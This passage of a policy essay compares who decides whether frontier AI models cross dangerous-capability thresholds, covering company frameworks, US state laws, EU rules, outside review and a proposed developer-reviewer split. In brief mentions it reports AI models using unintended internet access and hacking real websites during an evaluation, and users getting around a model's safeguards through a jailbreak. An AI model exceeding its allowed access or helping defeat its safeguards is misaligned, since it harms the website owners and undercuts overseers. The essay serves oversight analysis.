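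The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after that decision. They have a formal veto only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Otherwise, the board would have to rely on its ordinary powers over a chief executive. The trust can also demand an outside review, and it approves the reviewers. The Next Web and Zvi Mowshowitz both pointed out that it had not demanded one for the August 2026 Risk Report. METR later reviewed part of that report anyway.

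These rules cover the Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months. Anthropic announces most of its decisions about individual models in system cards on the day of release, and its policy describes those decisions in less detail. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" releases based on the company's risk assessments and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". When a threshold depends on words such as "significantly", whoever interprets the policy comes close to deciding whether a model has crossed it.

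OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and first judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its chair settles any disagreement within the group. But under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, and can reject the group's recommendations or act without waiting for them. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. The board can reverse decisions, a broader power than Anthropic's policy gives its board or trust.

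| | Anthropic (Risk Reports) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | Staff specialists | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Who can overrule them | Board or trust, by withholding approval in one kind of case | The board |
| When outsiders must review | A heavily redacted report covers a model past the AI research threshold, or the trust asks | Never, though OpenAI may invite them |
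| What the public sees | The report, with a notice of every redaction | Test results and the reasons for release, which OpenAI may summarise or redact |

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework assigned corporate bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, to approve the response plan that follows an alert. It was less specific than the other two companies' policies about who judges the capability result and who can reverse that judgment.

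Employees can act as another check because they see more than the public. At least 200 people at Anthropic receive the Risk Report without redactions and can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. Until July 2026, the unredacted report went to all staff with ordinary clearance. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation.

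A weakness of Anthropic's rule for mandatory outside review is that it applies only once Anthropic itself has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model has not crossed it, the rule does not require Anthropic to let an outsider check that verdict. The rule does not cover the biological thresholds, although the trust could still ask for a review of those verdicts.

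### What the law requires of a verdict

California, New York and the European Union mostly regulate how a developer reaches and reports its decision, and leave the decision itself to the developer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer assesses models against them. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

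SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption probably covers a company that announces "not reached" after careful but inconclusive tests, even if that determination proves wrong, but it does not cover a company that hides an alarming result. The law gives no state official the power to change the determination.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, including publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators first passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court might have had to decide whether a developer's "not reached" verdict was reasonable. The governor and legislators removed that ban in the final agreement.

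Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk in advance, allow a margin for uncertainty, and release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also send their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office and normally let independent evaluators test the model. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for these evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026).

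The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for these models since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Anthropic could still maintain that a model was below its own CB-2 threshold, but the Commission could order these measures anyway. Neither state law gives a regulator comparable power.

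Anthropic favours more outside control than any of these laws provides. In its policy, it recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. It expects national regulation to establish this, with countries agreeing on common standards of evidence, and suggests that auditors or standards bodies do the job voluntarily in the meantime. In a separate legislative proposal, Anthropic suggests that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the legal duties should cover.

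### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government overruled Anthropic without needing an AI law. Officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use its offensive hacking abilities. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic instead shut it off worldwide, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality in that time. Fable 5 and a second model were unavailable for 19 days, from 12 June until 1 July.

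The dispute was about how well the safeguards worked. Officials were not overturning a finding that the model fell below a cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy has no such threshold. The case shows how a government can block a model, but it gives little evidence of how well officials would judge a near-threshold result.

SecureBio argues that the government improvised. Officials raised their concerns in informal talks, with no established process for assessing the model or explaining the decision. SecureBio mentions no published test result behind the order and no criterion that Anthropic had to meet to end it. From this account, an outsider couldn't tell whether the models became available again because Anthropic had fixed something, because officials had learned more, or because the two sides had negotiated. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

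The order has a reasonable defence. If officials had credible evidence of a jailbreak, a long consultation would have given attackers time to use the jailbreak, and officials may have had good reasons not to publish the method. A withdrawal is also easy to reverse. But these are reasons for acting before explaining, and they grow weaker with time. The department could have published the type of evidence it had, the condition for lifting the order and a review date without revealing how to break the safeguards.

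The nationality rule also fitted the danger poorly, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. Export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, so a department that uses them to address a safeguard problem will tend to restrict the wrong people.

SecureBio sees the same lack of preparation in the earlier launch of Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it first gave access to selected companies and government agencies to let them find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before a wider release. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. A less careful developer could have released the model to everyone on the first day.

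SecureBio expects improvisation to be more dangerous in biology, where officials would disagree about both what counts as a dangerous capability and when a model has reached it. That is persuasive, given how long the CB-1 question has stayed open. However, SecureBio points out that biological harm requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. An attacker who gets useful instructions from a model may still need weeks or months. Unless an attack is already under way, a government would usually have days to examine the evidence, so a 90-minute deadline would be harder to justify than in cybersecurity.

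To prepare, SecureBio makes three proposals:

- The federal government would require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and would give some protection from liability to developers that submit to testing and address the risks it finds.
- Technical bodies would standardise the tests, so that a score means the same for every model.
- Advanced biological capabilities would be closed by default to users whose identity nobody has verified.

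SecureBio acknowledges that policymakers would still have to decide who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and what should happen then.

### Comparing the possible decision-makers

Each candidate is strong where another is weak, as this rough comparison shows.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Access | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on the model, uneven on weapons | Low | Hours to weeks | Full | Mostly to its owners, partly to the public |
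| Outside reviewer | Deep in its own field | Moderate | Weeks to months | Whatever the developer allows | Mostly to its reputation |
| Government institute | Strong, including classified knowledge | High towards developers, lower towards ministers | Weeks to months | Usually by agreement | To ministers and legislators |
| Regulator | Varies | As for an institute | Usually slow, very fast in an emergency | Can be compulsory | To courts and elected officials |
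| Rule fixed in advance | Only what its authors knew | High, if nobody can change it | Immediate | Needs honest test results | Easy for outsiders to check |

**Developers** can act before anyone else knows there is a problem. OpenAI was tightening its controls on Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability. An outside body would still have been asking for access at that point. Developers can also test versions of a model that don't refuse requests, watch the model over months of internal use, and retrain it if necessary.

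The obvious objection to letting developers decide is that they usually profit more from a verdict of "not reached". Even honest employees can find a respectable reason to discount almost any inconclusive result when their company is under pressure to release. Developers can also miss problems despite knowing their own systems well. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three of those cases. The company noticed only when an incident at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a review by Claude, but a developer's own model can hardly count as an independent reviewer. The review did raise one of Mowshowitz's concerns, that a company which knows what it will measure may come to optimise for it.

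**Outside reviewers** have no product to launch, and they can show that a correct conclusion is based on poor evidence, as METR (2026) did for Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research. A developer has little reason to look for that kind of error when it likes the conclusion.

SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report describes how a similar check could work in biology. The assessor would receive all the non-public data behind the determination, ask the company follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions about the risk. This would be especially useful for CB-2, where the determination depends on what a few specialists wrote about a model. An assessor who read all their comments could tell whether "poor strategic judgment" was a common finding or was based on only two complaints.

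Such a reviewer's independence depends on how it is funded and whether developers invite it to assess their models. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of its assessments, never lets payment depend on the results, and discloses the funding. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some test questions private to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the ones a company might have seen. These are good rules, but a developer can still choose not to invite SecureBio back after a critical report.

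Anthropic's conditions for formal reviewers are stricter on conflicts of interest. Anthropic excludes organisations and individuals with a financial interest in the company, and individuals with close personal ties to it, including people who share a home with an employee. It also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies. Few organisations have the necessary expertise and meet all these conditions. Anthropic describes formal outside review as an experiment.

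Limited access is a more immediate problem. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks, and that two of them, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can question the model and see its answers, with minimal background information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
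| AL2 | They can see some of the model's internal workings and substantial information about it | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | They can examine and fine-tune the whole model, with comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

By this standard, an outsider whose agreement decides a near-threshold case should have AL3 access. The extra access would reduce the risk of missing or exaggerating a dangerous ability. It would also give more people a chance to leak trade secrets, copy the weights or misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage this with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and secure reading rooms, which other industries already use. That seems right for a few reviewers on site, but less plausible if every model needed several teams working from different countries.

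The slowness of outside review may be harder to fix. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, after Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic's current policy asks formal reviewers to comment within 30 days, but Claude Opus 5.5 followed Mythos 5.1 by only three weeks. Because a Risk Report mainly covers models already in use, even a prompt review usually arrives after the release it might have prevented. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and trust see the report.

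**Government institutes** can use classified information that companies and private reviewers are not allowed to see. OpenAI's framework treats nuclear weapons as a subject for further research and sets no High or Critical threshold for them, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. An institute with cleared staff can do that work, and it has no financial stake in the result. The UK institute's test of Astra shows that a public body can build evaluations as demanding as a developer's.

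But that test appeared three months after Astra's release, and an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation can't demand earlier access to a model. If it gained the power to block releases, companies might also be less willing to share doubtful results with it informally. CSIS proposes a role that avoids this problem, in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with other agencies, national laboratories and independent experts on tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Developers could then no longer choose the most flattering comparison, although somebody would still have to decide what the results meant.

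**Regulators** are the only candidates that can bind every developer in their territory, which matters because one company's precautions may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Regulators also answer to courts and elected officials, whereas nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can remove an officer who misjudges a threshold. Anthropic supports third-party control largely because it sees a need for a common standard.

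The June withdrawal shows the main risk, which is that a government may act for reasons other than the danger a threshold describes, and can use powers designed for something else. An ordinary regulator might instead have too few specialists and a procedure that takes longer than the model stays in use. Its power also ends at the border, so the Commission could order a model off the European market while people elsewhere, including attackers, continued to use it.

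**Rules fixed in advance** remove the temptation to reinterpret results just before a release. Mowshowitz wants a much higher bar for relaxing such rules. He expects people in a hurry to launch to find reasons why a particular case should not count. He still wants it to be possible to relax the rules, since companies would otherwise never write strict ones.

Anthropic's experience partly supports the objection that rules fixed in advance become outdated. Under its first policy, a model that passed at least half of a set of tasks testing autonomous abilities would trigger a fixed response. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought abilities at that level called for ASL-3. It also stopped having its board approve tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. If Anthropic was right about the danger,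 its original rule would have required unnecessary safeguards. But Anthropic, which would have had to pay for those safeguards, also decided that the rule was wrong, and fixing a rule in advance should prevent a company from making that decision for itself.

Even if a rule can't settle the final verdict, it can still work well for setting which results need a second opinion, who gives it, and which safeguards apply in the meantime. Those choices don't depend on knowing exactly how dangerous the model is.

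### Dividing the decision

A developer's incentives suggest one way to divide the work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A neutral judge would announce "not reached" for 90% of harmless models and 20% of dangerous ones. A developer that leans towards release would announce it for 98% of harmless models and 60% of dangerous ones.

| Verdict | Chance the model is dangerous, if the judge is neutral | If the developer leans towards release |
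|---|---|---|
| "Reached" | 67% | 83% |
| "Not reached" | 5% | 13% |

A developer has an interest in finding that its model has not reached a threshold, which makes its "not reached" less trustworthy and its "reached" more so. This suggests treating the two findings differently. For example, the developer could raise a rating by itself at any time, but in a doubtful case it would need an outsider's agreement before announcing "not reached".

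If the outsider is as accurate as the neutral judge and makes its mistakes independently of the developer, requiring both to clear a model would let through 12% of dangerous models (0.6 × 0.2), compared with 60% for the developer alone. It would also hold back about 12% of harmless models (1 − 0.98 × 0.90), up from 2%. A model cleared by both would have about a 3.3% chance of being dangerous.

These benefits shrink if the outsider relies on the developer's evidence. If the outsider wrongly cleared only dangerous models that the developer had also cleared, 20% of dangerous models would get through. If it accepted the developer's summary, the figure would stay at 60%. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to run some tests independently, because just signing off on a system card would add very little.

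If the developer also decided which cases were doubtful, it could avoid outside review by calling its verdict clear. A better trigger for review would be a result that exceeds a line the developer published in advance. OpenAI's indicative thresholds already work similarly, since the advisory group may clear a model that crosses none of them. Under the illustrative rule, crossing any line would require outside review. Astra's Critical assessment in biology would not have needed it, since the model crossed none of the four lines, but Mythos 5's CB-2 assessment would have, because the model beat the benchmarks on both automated tests.

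The trigger would then give a developer a reason to set its thresholds too high. The reviewer should therefore examine them before the tests begin, when neither side knows which verdict the thresholds will lead to.

During the review, the developer would apply the higher threshold's safeguards. This would have required little change for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was already blocking nearly all biology questions. A company without such safeguards would have to wait for the review to finish, which could be expensive. To limit the delay, reviewers could assess closely related models together, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports, and look only at what had changed since the last review.

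Reviewers also have an incentive to be too cautious. They will face severe criticism if they clear a model that later helps an attacker, while few people will notice if they hold back a harmless one. They may therefore refuse to agree whenever there is any doubt, which would make "not reached" almost impossible to obtain. One remedy would be to ask reviewers for a written explanation and the probability that the model has reached the threshold, and to set in advance the probability below which the model passes. A company should not choose its own reviewer each time, or it will learn which one is most lenient. The trust's power to approve reviewers at Anthropic partly guards against this, and a public body could assign reviewers for the whole industry.

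Anthropic already requires its board and trust to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing, which is where a company's reasoning is most likely to become self-serving. It could extend this requirement to any "not reached" verdict it describes as uncertain, without waiting for a new law. The trust is an internal body, but it could commission an outside review before approving the verdict.

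According to SecureBio, Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to study a more independent version, in which expert-led "independent verification organizations" would check AI systems against safety benchmarks. Developers would submit their systems voluntarily and earn a seal of approval if they passed. SecureBio presents this as a first step towards the system it wants. But a voluntary seal would mostly attract companies that expect to pass, and customers may not care about a risk that falls mainly on other people.

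A seal also needs a valid test, and standardising a test does not make it valid. SecureBio combines several biology benchmarks into one index, on which some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse more questions. To judge capability, a verifier would have to test versions without those refusals. A reader commenting on SecureBio's article asked how anyone could show that a model with a higher index score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. An outside verifier would face the same question as Anthropic, and would need money for its own laboratory trials to answer it.

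Governments could keep an emergency power alongside any of these arrangements. To avoid another improvised withdrawal, a law could, for example, let officials suspend access to a model at once but require them to give written reasons within a few days and state what would end the suspension. They would also have to let an independent panel with security clearance examine the secret evidence. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have acted within 90 minutes in June, but it would have had to defend the decision well before the 19 days were over.
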